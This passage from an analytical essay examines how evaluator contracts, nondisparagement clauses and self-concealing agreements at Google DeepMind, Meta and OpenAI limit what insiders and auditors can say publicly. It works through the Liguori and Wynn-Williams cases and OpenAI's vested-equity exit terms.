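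### What an evaluator must be free to say

Companies and evaluators can defend these agreements by arguing that confidentiality gets evaluators access and that this access improves safety. The first claim is plainly true in many cases. OpenAI would hardly have given 1,300 transcripts of raw reasoning to people who were free to post them online.

An evaluator who works entirely in secret can still make a model safer, much as a private consultant might. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI could repair them whether or not anyone published the details.

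The argument fails when a company uses the evaluator's name to reassure the public. Suppose a model is dangerous and a competent evaluator has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the company hires one evaluator and must disclose the result, the public has a 30% chance of seeing a mistaken approval. Now suppose the company secretly hires three evaluators and can veto the release of each report. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses the danger is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The company can publish that evaluator's report and suppress the others, so the public is more than twice as likely to see a mistaken approval, even though every evaluator was honest.

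The veto and the hidden relationship together cause this damage. If the public knew that three evaluators had tested the model, it could ask why only one had reported. So an evaluator should at least be free to reveal that an evaluation took place, even if the company ended it early, and to publish an unfavorable conclusion. It should also be free to describe what access it had, what was out of scope, who paid, and what rights the company had over the text and data. If the company redacts anything, the evaluator should be able to tell readers whether the missing material affects the conclusion. The company can still protect its training methods and any hazardous details, and can ask for a short delay with a fixed end date to fix a flaw.

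METR's terms at OpenAI in August 2026 met several of these conditions, but the company's right to redact any nonpublic information was too broad. Some evaluators are trying to settle such terms in advance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency. If most good evaluators insisted on a shared standard, a company could not simply choose the evaluator who accepts the most secrecy. Donors can help less. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it easier to refuse a company's money, but it still needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

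## Nondisparagement clauses

Nondisparagement clauses protect reputations, unlike evaluators' contracts, which mostly protect information. Two drew attention in 2026, one in Google DeepMind's contracts and one that Meta has been enforcing against a former executive since March 2025.

### The parts of a clause

A nondisparagement clause binds the person who signs it, not a spouse, colleague or publisher, although drafters often add that the signer may not encourage others to disparage the company. It usually protects many more people than it binds. One law firm's severance template covers statements about the company, its "business affairs and financial condition", and its directors, officers, employees, agents and representatives, including those the signer has never met.

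The template also limits the clause to statements made to media outlets, industry groups, financial institutions, and the company's current or former employees, consultants, clients and customers. Other nondisparagement clauses cover statements to anyone. The template's list leaves out regulators and friends outside the industry, but a public blog post would reach all the listed groups.

Some clauses last for a fixed period, such as two years. If a clause has no end date, the signer has to assume it lasts for life.

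Truth is a defense only if the clause says so. The template forbids "false, disparaging or derogatory statements", and because of the "or", a true statement that makes people think less of the company is a breach. A clause that forbade only false statements would add little to what defamation law already forbids, but it would let the company sue for breach of contract and perhaps recover the money it had paid.

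Nondisparagement clauses differ more in the remedies they give the company than in what they prohibit. The usual remedy is damages, which require the company to show how much the breach cost it. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical researcher, breaks the clause in her settlement by writing a post that calls the company's safety policy weak. To recover much, the company would have to find a customer, investor or recruit who turned away because of her post and put a figure on the loss, which it probably could not do.

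Drafters can get around this problem by requiring the signer to repay the severance or settlement money after a breach, or by fixing a sum in advance for each breach (liquidated damages). American courts generally enforce a fixed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is really a penalty. OpenAI's exit agreements put much more at risk because they threatened equity that employees had already earned.

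A company can also ask for an order requiring the person to stop disparaging it. American judges are reluctant to forbid speech in advance, but many of these disputes go to a private arbitrator, who may be more willing. Some arbitration bodies will appoint an emergency arbitrator to rule within days, before anyone has heard the full case. An arbitrator cannot punish a person who disobeys, but the company can ask a court to confirm the order, and disobeying the court's judgment may be contempt.

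### Why employers ask for one, and how many do

The usual argument for a nondisparagement clause starts with a dismissal. A manager may have fired someone partly because of colleagues' complaints and be unable to explain this without exposing those colleagues. The person leaves with an incomplete idea of what happened and is angry enough to publish it. The company cannot easily answer, because a reply might reveal private facts about other staff or give the former employee new grounds to sue. If both sides have promised to keep quiet, the quarrel is less likely to grow.

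Colleagues have their own interest in nondisparagement clauses. If a former subordinate calls a middle manager a liar on a professional forum, the manager has no press office to respond. A defamation suit would be slow and expensive, and it would fail if the judge considered the remark an opinion.

Companies offer severance pay in exchange for a nondisparagement agreement and a release of legal claims. Even an employer that expects to win a wrongful dismissal suit may prefer paying a few weeks' salary to paying lawyers. An employee who refuses loses only money the company did not owe, which makes this a much fairer bargain than one in which refusal costs the employee vested equity.

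These are good reasons to restrict what is said about a dismissal and the people involved in it, but most clauses cover more. They do not justify barring an engineer from criticizing the company's products or government contracts, or making the promise last for decades. They are also a poor fit for a clause signed at hiring, when there is no dispute to end and the company pays nothing extra for the promise. Employers have a separate reason to limit public attacks by current employees, because colleagues have to trust each other and outsiders may mistake an employee's view for the company's, but that reason mostly disappears when the employee leaves.

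There are only informal estimates of how common nondisparagement clauses are in startups' severance agreements. One startup founder had received two severance templates, one from a prominent venture investor and one from a prominent law firm, and both included a nondisparagement clause. So did the top three search results for a severance template. The founder also asked the chatbot Claude, which estimated that 70% to 80% of startups use a similar clause.

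Five templates are too few to show how common the clause is, and the chatbot's figure is a guess. Templates also show what lawyers propose, which may differ from what people sign after negotiating. Still, the clause is probably routine in American startup severance agreements. If so, its presence in a particular company's severance letter is weak evidence that managers had something to hide, since they may have copied it without much thought. The estimates don't cover clauses in hiring contracts, where Google DeepMind put its own.

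### Google DeepMind's lifetime clauses

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London in May 2023 as a research engineer and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she came to object to two of Google's contracts. One was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. Google has said this work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. The other, which became public in April 2026, lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive against the Pentagon deal, without success.

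Liguori stopped work the day after the Pentagon contract was announced, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She formally resigned on October 20.

Her contract barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company is worth about $3.5 trillion. She still gave interviews to the BBC and others, and urged colleagues to speak out too. In Ette Media's interview *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she distinguished "our perception of the boundaries" from "the real boundaries".

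Much of what Liguori said judged facts that newspapers had already reported, but some of it was not public. For example, she told Breese that a senior manager had refused to let her team discuss Nimbus in a meeting, and that the company had deleted links she posted internally if they contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. An ordinary confidentiality agreement might well cover those details, so a former employee in her position would have to worry about confidentiality as well as nondisparagement.

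Liguori's interviews led colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found similar terms. The *Washington Post* examined one contract and reported on November 3 that the ban continued after employment and had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Some staff posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984* in an internal discussion of the clause. The number of people with such a contract is not public, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

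The dispute soon widened beyond military contracts. Biddle contrasts Liguori with researchers who have left AI companies because they fear that AI might turn against humanity. But the concern of the two current employees who spoke anonymously to the *Post* extended to public warnings about AI's dangers in general. Wilkins reports that one of them said criticism by insiders was often "the only way that people find out about the harms". A ban on criticizing the company covers both objections to a weapons contract and warnings about an unsafe model.

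Google's promise not to enforce the clause against former employees came from an executive speaking to UK staff. Its change to new contracts seems fairly narrow. Spider's Web and Radar Digital report that, according to the *Post*, Google removed the part that extended the ban beyond employment. New recruits apparently still promise not to criticize the company while they work there, and the executive's assurance did not cover current staff. DeepMind researchers may therefore have to resign before they can publicly criticize Google without breaking their contracts. Google says staff can raise safety concerns internally.

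Breese presents the executive's statement as Google backing down. Google describes non-enforcement as its existing practice, so it is hard to tell how much its policy changed. But employees now know about the policy, which someone who had read only the contract would have had no reason to expect.

Staff who signed the old contracts want Google to amend those as well, arguing that executives' assurances leave them uncertain about what they can say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The worry is reasonable even if the executives are sincere. Without a signed amendment, a lawyer advising a former employee on a critical article would have to start from the old contract and look for legal arguments against enforcing it. If English law governs the contract, the lawyer could argue that Google may not go back on an assurance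 the employee relied on. But the employee would need to prove exactly what the executive said and to whom it applied, and a court might still let Google withdraw the assurance for the future with reasonable notice. British whistleblowing law would protect some disclosures regardless of the contract, but not every public criticism.

Spider's Web rightly notes, in Google's favor, that employees do not become impartial by criticizing their employer. They may misjudge a risk or not know the wider context, and many of Liguori's former colleagues would surely dispute her claim that "no good can be done" at Google. But Google is free to answer its critics and has far more means to do so than they have. The possibility that a critic is wrong is a weak reason to keep a term that the company says it will not use.

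### Meta's action against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now part of Meta, from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, published on March 11, 2025, accuses senior figures of misconduct and sexual harassment, and describes a willingness to cooperate with Chinese censorship to enter the Chinese market. Meta disputes the allegations and says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behavior, according to The Next Web (2026). The case is relevant because Meta is now a large AI developer and because it shows in some detail what a company can do with a nondisparagement clause, though the book itself has little to do with AI safety.

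Accounts differ on which contract contained the clause. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, writes that Wynn-Williams signed it when she joined the company, and KQED reports that she signed it while she was an employee. The better evidence points to her severance agreement. The Washington Times (2025), reporting on the arbitrator's ruling, traces the arbitrator's appointment to a 2017 severance agreement. Meta says that the severance agreement included the clause, and her lawyers at Selendy Gay say the same in *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026).

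This means that Meta paid for the promise. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that, according to the company, she accepted $780,000. A DeepMind engineer who signed a clause as a condition of being hired got the job but no separate payment for staying silent afterward.

Meta began the arbitration on March 7, 2025, four days before the book came out, and applied for an emergency order to stop its publication and distribution, according to PPC Land. Meta also named the publisher, Macmillan, and its imprint Flatiron Books, although neither had signed the severance agreement. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing that Wynn-Williams did not attend. Macmillan attended and argued that the arbitration agreement did not bind it, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

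On March 12, Gowen found that Meta was likely to succeed in its claim that Wynn-Williams had broken the clause, and that it would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. His six-page decision ordered her to stop promoting the book and to make no disparaging, critical or otherwise harmful remarks about Meta, according to Law360's *ICDR emergency arbitrator enforces non-disparagement clause* (2025). It also required her to halt publication and distribution as far as she could, and to retract earlier disparaging remarks. The ban applied even to statements she believed were true.

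The decision granted Meta no relief against the publishers. Macmillan said it was "appalled" by Meta's tactics and would continue to promote the book, according to the NZ Herald. The memoir became a bestseller. So the order did not keep her allegations from the public, but it stopped her from publicly explaining them, answering objections or correcting mistakes, though she was the person best placed to do so.

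The order was also only interim. Gowen had decided that Meta would probably win, and because truth was not a defense, he did not have to decide whether the book was accurate.

In June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California. She says in the suit that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each violation of the clause, according to *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026). At that rate, sixteen violations would cost her $800,000, more than Meta says it paid her. The total would depend heavily on how an arbitrator counted violations, since an interview with ten critical remarks might count as one or ten.

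The suit also alleges that Meta sent people to her public appearances to photograph her and record that she said nothing about the company or the book. She sat on a panel at a British literary festival in 2026 without speaking, and according to the suit, Meta objected because the other panelists were critics of the company. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, Meta has treated appearing alongside its critics as a possible breach, which goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of "disparage".

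Wynn-Williams wants the court to set aside the interim order and declare the nondisparagement and arbitration terms of her severance agreement unenforceable. She argues that she signed under duress and that the order is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Her motion, *Notice of Motions and Motions* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), relies on the First Amendment and the federal statute that lets courts set aside arbitration awards.

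Both grounds are difficult. The First Amendment restrains the government, so she has to persuade the judge that it applies to a private arbitrator's order made under a contract she signed. The arbitration statute allows a court to set aside an award for a few serious defects, such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not for an ordinary mistake of law. Duress is hard to establish because American courts seldom accept that a person who took a large payment had no real choice.

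Meta says she took the money and broke the agreement. It calls the book "riddled with false claims" and says she is using the lawsuit to sell copies. It also says an arbitrator has already ruled that the book broke the agreement, a stronger claim than the March 2025 finding that Meta was likely to prove a breach. At a hearing in August 2026, the company argued that by accepting the payment she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes.

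Meta's position has some merit. If people could keep the money and break the promise, employers would offer less for such promises, and future employees who wanted the money more than the right to complain would be worse off. This argument supports making her return some or all of the $780,000, but it is a much weaker defense of an open-ended ban on true statements, or of damages that could exceed the original payment.

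The order still applied in late November 2026, when Wynn-Williams published an essay in the *Guardian* about living under it. In a passage Wilkins quotes, she wrote, "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them." She also wrote that she feared being bankrupted.

### The same promise with and without enforcement

Liguori has been free to give interviews and Wynn-Williams has not, probably because Google and Meta made different choices about enforcement rather than because the wording of their clauses differed. Both clauses restricted criticism after the job ended, and neither seems to have made an exception for true statements. The companies' reasons differed somewhat. Meta had paid a large sum for its clause, and Wynn-Williams's book made personal accusations against Meta's most senior executives. Google would have had to sue a departing engineer over her objections to military contracts,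 which would have brought those contracts more publicity.

An employee reading a similar clause cannot know which choice the employer will make. Suppose a former engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the company will sue, and that a suit would cost £500,000 in lawyers' fees and damages. The expected loss is £5,000, which a well-paid engineer might accept to give an important warning. But the engineer would actually lose either nothing or £500,000, and the larger loss could mean losing a house. A small chance of a lawsuit can therefore deter someone who would have paid £5,000 to speak.

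Meta's action may also affect people who never worked there, because it shows that a large company can obtain an order within a week and pursue a critic for more than a year. Debra Katz, one of Wynn-Williams's lawyers, argues that every Meta employee who signed a forced arbitration agreement is watching the case. Katz has an interest in saying so, but employees at other AI companies with similar contracts have probably drawn a lesson from it.

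## OpenAI's exit agreements and vested equity

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it, and offered in return only equity they had already earned. Meta, by contrast, gave Wynn-Williams new money for a similar promise. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox exposed OpenAI's practice in two reports in May 2024, and published many of the documents with the second.

### From the hiring papers to the exit papers

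OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which gave the holder a claim on the company's future profits. Many employees earned more in units than in salary. They tended to assume that the company could not take back vested units, just as it could not take back salary it had already paid.

Under the papers employees signed on joining, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. The employees Piper interviewed had paid little attention to this term. Even a careful reader might not have worried, because a general release is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims.

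The release that OpenAI gave departing employees went much further. It required them never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reports that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Employees also had to accept arbitration, a ban on recruiting former colleagues and a broad promise of "noninterference". In exchange, they kept their units, but anyone who signed and later broke the agreement could still lose them.

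Some people had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, the company warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said it was "just doing things by the book". OpenAI seems to have extended the deadline for people who kept pressing, but most gave in. Federal law gives older employees at least 21 days to consider a release of age discrimination claims, usually with far less money at stake.

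Companies normally pay severance for such promises. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### Exclusion from share sales

One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then dropped its warning that it could cancel his units and instead warned him, in new papers, that unless he signed he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Tender events are organized sales in which staff of a private company can sell their equity, so without access to them he might not be able to sell the units he kept.

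For someone who needs the money, being barred from selling vested equity comes close to having it cancelled. Shareholders in a public company can sell on any trading day, but OpenAI's staff could sell only when the company arranged it, which it had done three times by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). No stock market listing was expected, and the company was too expensive for anyone to buy. A person shut out of the sales therefore could not get money from their equity until OpenAI went public, started paying out profits or let them sell. OpenAI could exclude people this way and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

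Excluding an employee from a sale also carried less legal risk for the company than taking away her units, since she could sue for the value of lost units. To challenge an exclusion, she would have to show that she had a right to take part, and the incorporation papers of OpenAI's equity holding company gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could.

OpenAI already treated current and former employees differently when they sold shares. Former employees typically sold months after current ones, and in at least two sales they could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff. People who had gone to work for competitors sold separately, directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI had a reasonable basis for this last rule because it had to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer, and that information had previously included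 details of unfinished negotiations with Microsoft. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over such sales. But OpenAI could keep details of its Microsoft negotiations from competitors' employees without requiring anyone to promise not to criticize the company.

Another clause let OpenAI buy out a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". This alarmed staff because they had to report a fair market value of $0 to the US tax authorities each time they received units. Their fear was understandable but probably exaggerated, since a tax valuation on the day of a grant does not determine what the units are worth years later, when investors are paying large sums for them. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

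### Kokotajlo's refusal and the release of former staff

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in May 2024 that the equity provision had been in place since 2019. That fits the account of a former employee who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was only a nonprofit. This person had no equity, so the exit agreement contained no threat involving equity, according to a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about which former staff were still bound by nondisparagement agreements.

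The practice came to light after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and he refused to sign the exit papers. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose by refusing made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticize the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

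Even after he refused to sign the exit agreement, the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing what he had learned at work. But he had not promised to keep the exit agreement secret, and he confirmed publicly that he had given up the money to avoid signing it.

Piper's first report appeared on May 17. OpenAI responded that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

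The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized on X. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. He added that the team had been correcting the papers for about a month, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

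That offer put the burden on people who had promised not to mention the agreement. OpenAI went further after Piper's second report, which appeared on May 22. Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions from staff that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On May 23 the company wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It dropped nondisparagement from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the promise "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

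If OpenAI has kept its word, Kokotajlo never lost his units, but when he refused to sign the exit agreement in April, he had good reason to think he would.

Some observers doubted that the message was legally binding, since former employees gave nothing in return for it. That may matter less than it seems, because California's civil code lets someone who is owed an obligation release the other party in writing without receiving anything new. At least one former employee received an email stating that OpenAI "is releasing you" from the clause. A message that only promised not to enforce the clause would be weaker.

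The exception for mutual clauses is a more serious limit. Releasing only the employee would have been a concession, because OpenAI would still have been bound, but it could have offered to release both sides. People who had negotiated mutual clauses were probably senior or had left after a dispute, and such people often know the most. Bloomberg described those released as "a majority" of past employees, and some former employees have never said publicly whether they were released.

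### What the executives knew

The documents raise doubts about the executives' accounts. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and said it was "on me" that it had lasted so long. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly told departing employees they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Lightcap had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Exit papers dated April 29, 2024, about a week after the discovery Kwon described, still contained similar terms.

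Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on April 10, 2023. They contained the 60-day rule and the discretion over share sales, and let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. Vox asked how these clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologized again for the distress to former staff.

Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggest Altman did know. His signature proves that he approved the terms but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers drafted. It is harder to explain how the practice went unnoticed for so long. If Altman knew that departing employees routinely promised lifelong silence, he might have wondered what they received in return.

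In an April 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, made the much stronger accusation that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). The declaration accompanied a brief that the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI declined to accept. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation.

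Markov works for a competitor, but he also told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money by damaging the company. That is a reason to take him seriously, but it does not settle what Altman knew. The signatures do show that people at the top of the company approved the terms, whether or not they had read them.

### Whether the agreement was enforceable

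A departing employee who challenged the agreement could have argued first that it lacked consideration. If the vested units already belonged to the employee, as earned vacation pay does, OpenAI gave nothing in exchange for the promise of silence.

OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the units had never fully belonged to the employee, because the hiring papers made them conditional on signing a release. But this argument works only if the employee had agreed to sign the specific release OpenAI demanded, and the hiring papers apparently did not set out its terms.

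If "general release" had its ordinary meaning, a departing employee could have met the condition by signing a simple waiver of claims, and OpenAI had no right to cancel units because someone refused to promise more. If it meant whatever OpenAI chose to write, the company could have demanded almost anything in exchange for pay that employees had already earned, and courts are reluctant to read contracts that way. The seven-day deadline had a similar weakness, since the hiring papers allowed 60 days.

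One signer wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they had later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially on a strict reading of the nondisparagement clause. The signer had sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to them that the company could take the equity back or block its sale.

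The argument has several limits. Contracts can define their terms, and if OpenAI's hiring papers defined "general release" broadly enough, the employee's surprise was legally their own fault. A court might have more sympathy for someone who had no chance to negotiate, but that does not obviously describe AI researchers with several job offers. OpenAI may also have given some departing employees something new, such as severance pay or a promise not to disparage them. Courts generally ask only whether something of value was given in return (consideration), not whether the exchange was fair.

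The milder-sounding threat about share sales may have made the contract more enforceable. If OpenAI could choose who sold, a place in the next sale was something the departing employee was not already entitled to, so it could serve as consideration for the promise.

The argument was also much stronger for people who had not yet signed. Someone who had signed, kept the units and sold some of them would have had to explain why the agreement should bind OpenAI but not them. Even a win might have had little practical effect, because a ruling that OpenAI could not cancel the units would not by itself have required it to let the holder sell them. American contract law does, however, generally require a company to use its discretion in good faith.

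No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's exit terms. The exit agreement sent disputes to arbitration, so a challenge might have produced a private decision that didn't help the next former employee to bring one.

### What speaking could cost

Suppose that Ruth's 3,000 vested units are worth $2 million, that her company uses OpenAI's terms, and that she thinks the company's right to cancel the units probably would not survive a challenge. She puts the chance that cancellation stands at 20%. If the company would certainly try it, speaking carries an expected loss of

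0.20 × $2,000,000 = $400,000

before she pays a lawyer. She is 80% confident that she is right about the law, and the risk still costs her more than most people earn in several years. To bring the expected loss down to $20,000, she would have to be 99% confident.

The 20% is invented, but the example shows why the short deadline mattered. If two weeks with a good employment lawyer would persuade Ruth that the chance was 5%, her expected loss would fall to $100,000, but a seven-day deadline may prevent her from finding this out.

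The company's power to exclude her from sales adds to the cost. Suppose that if she keeps her units, there is a 50% chance the company can shut her out of sales for five years. If she discounts future money at 10% a year, $2 million in five years is worth about $1.24 million today, a loss of roughly $760,000. The extra expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × $760,000, or about $300,000, which brings the total to around $700,000.

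This assumes that the units hold their value. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in February 2024 to $852 billion in August 2026. New investment diluted existing holders, so each unit gained less than that, but someone OpenAI had kept from selling in 2024 might well have ended up richer than a colleague who sold. Nobody could have counted on this, and it would not have helped someone who needed the money sooner.

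The figures are much larger than the hypothetical Google engineer's expected loss of £5,000, partly because OpenAI would not have had to go to court. To get money from a former employee under an ordinary nondisparagement clause, a company must bring a claim and prove it. OpenAI controlled the equity, so it could have canceled the units or left someone off a list and waited for the former employee to sue. The threat could work without being carried out, so OpenAI's statement that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity is weak evidence that the terms were harmless.

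The pressure also continued after employees left, because those who signed still risked losing any unsold units if they criticized the company.

### Exit terms and share sales since May 2024

Piper had urged OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone from share sales for refusing to sign or for criticizing the company. In early June a spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure", and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Later that month the company changed its rules, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The table compares the powers in the original documents with what OpenAI had promised by the end of June.

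| Power in the documents | OpenAI's position by late June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancel a leaver's vested units for not signing | Has never done so and never will |
| Cut a dismissed employee's vested units to zero | The promise never to take away vested equity seems to cover this |
| Decide who may sell in a tender offer | Same sale limit for current and former staff, including those at competitors, but current staff come first if there are too few buyers |
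| Buy back units at fair market value | Will not enforce this, and will revise the documents |
| Enforce lifelong nondisparagement | Dropped from standard exit papers, and former staff released unless the clause was mutual |

The new rules removed most of the ways OpenAI had treated former employees worse than current ones. They still fell slightly short of what Piper had asked for, because setting equal limits for everyone in a sale does not guarantee that a critic can take part. Whistleblowers also complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements, as US Senator Grassley (2024) noted in an August letter to Altman.

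Former employees have since taken part in much larger sales of OpenAI stock. In December 2024 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock that current and former staff had received more than two years earlier, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock, with a limit of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

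These sales probably weakened OpenAI's hold over its former staff as much as the new promises did, since someone who has sold everything has no equity left to lose. A stock market listing would weaken it further. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but has not announced a date, according to 李 in *IPO前再套现*. The 2024 threat concerned sales that OpenAI might arrange "as a private company". Once the shares trade publicly, former employees should not need OpenAI's invitation to sell, although they may first have to wait out a lockup, a period after listing when insiders cannot sell.

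Newer staff can still leave with valuable shares that they cannot yet sell, because their equity now starts vesting sooner. OpenAI used to make new employees work for 12 months before any equity vested. It cut this to six months in April 2025 and abolished the wait that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Roytburg's *'I'm just stuck'* (2026) reports that Andrew Ho, a researcher, left in July 2026 after eight months with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the listing and lockup. The next morning he warned former colleagues on X that the leading AI companies were overvalued, and advised them to sell if they could.

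Ho's post would have been risky under the old exit agreement because calling the company overvalued is disparaging. He and Markov both criticized OpenAI while much of their wealth was still in its equity, so holding equity does not silence everyone. But Ho was leaving to start a business and did not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing, and the news would not have covered people who decided to keep quiet.

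OpenAI also revised its policy on employees who raise concerns and published it in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society, whether or not it involves a breach of the law. It defines retaliation as "any adverse action" taken because someone used their rights under the policy, or intended to discourage people from raising concerns. On its face, this is broad enough to include shutting someone out of a share sale. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

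The policy's stated purpose is to protect employees' right to make protected disclosures, so it does not generally allow them to criticize OpenAI in public. A former researcher's freedom to publish an article calling the company's safety work inadequate depends more on the May 2024 changes, and on whether OpenAI has put them into a document it cannot revise alone.

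## Agreements that forbid mentioning the agreement

OpenAI's exit papers also required people to hide that they had signed them. A self-concealing clause like this forbids signers to reveal that an agreement, or a clause in it, exists. In mid-2024 it emerged that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had also used such clauses.

### What outsiders lose

Outsiders have a fair idea of what an ordinary confidentiality agreement keeps from them. People assume that a former engineer at an AI company has signed one, so they don't take her silence about training methods to mean that there is nothing to tell. A nondisparagement clause has much the same effect if the signer can mention it. If Ruth, the invented researcher, tells people that she took a settlement and isn't allowed to criticize her old company, they don't learn her opinion of it, but they know not to mistake her silence for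 approval.

Suppose a job applicant asks ten former employees what the company was like. Six liked it and say so. The other four disliked it but have signed nondisparagement clauses. If those four can mention the clauses, the applicant hears six recommendations and four refusals to comment, and will probably ask more questions. If they can't mention the clauses, they have to change the subject or say they are busy, and the applicant hears six recommendations and no hint of a complaint.

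People who have signed an agreement they may not mention must either lie or breach it to answer a direct question about whether they signed, and refusing to answer may reveal it. In the spring of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked a former OpenAI employee on the forum whether he had signed an NDA on leaving, and he replied, "No comment." One reader inferred from several such replies that OpenAI had an agreement its signers could not mention, and Kelsey Piper's reporting soon confirmed this. But a refusal to answer can reveal an agreement only when someone is already suspicious enough to ask.

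Habryka had drawn a similar distinction when discussing another company's severance terms. He thought it was fine to accept information in confidence, despite the drawbacks. He saw a nondisparagement clause as different because it commits the signer to passing on filtered evidence, and keeping the clause secret hides the filtering from others.

Companies often want secrecy so that the next person they dismiss won't learn what the last one got and ask for the same. One law firm's severance template therefore requires the departing employee to keep the "terms and contents" of the agreement confidential. The nondisparagement clause is one of those terms, so it is confidential too, perhaps unintentionally. A company can reasonably be excused for not noticing this problem, but it has little excuse for leaving it in place, since adding one sentence would let people mention the clause while keeping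 the payment secret.

### Anthropic's agreements

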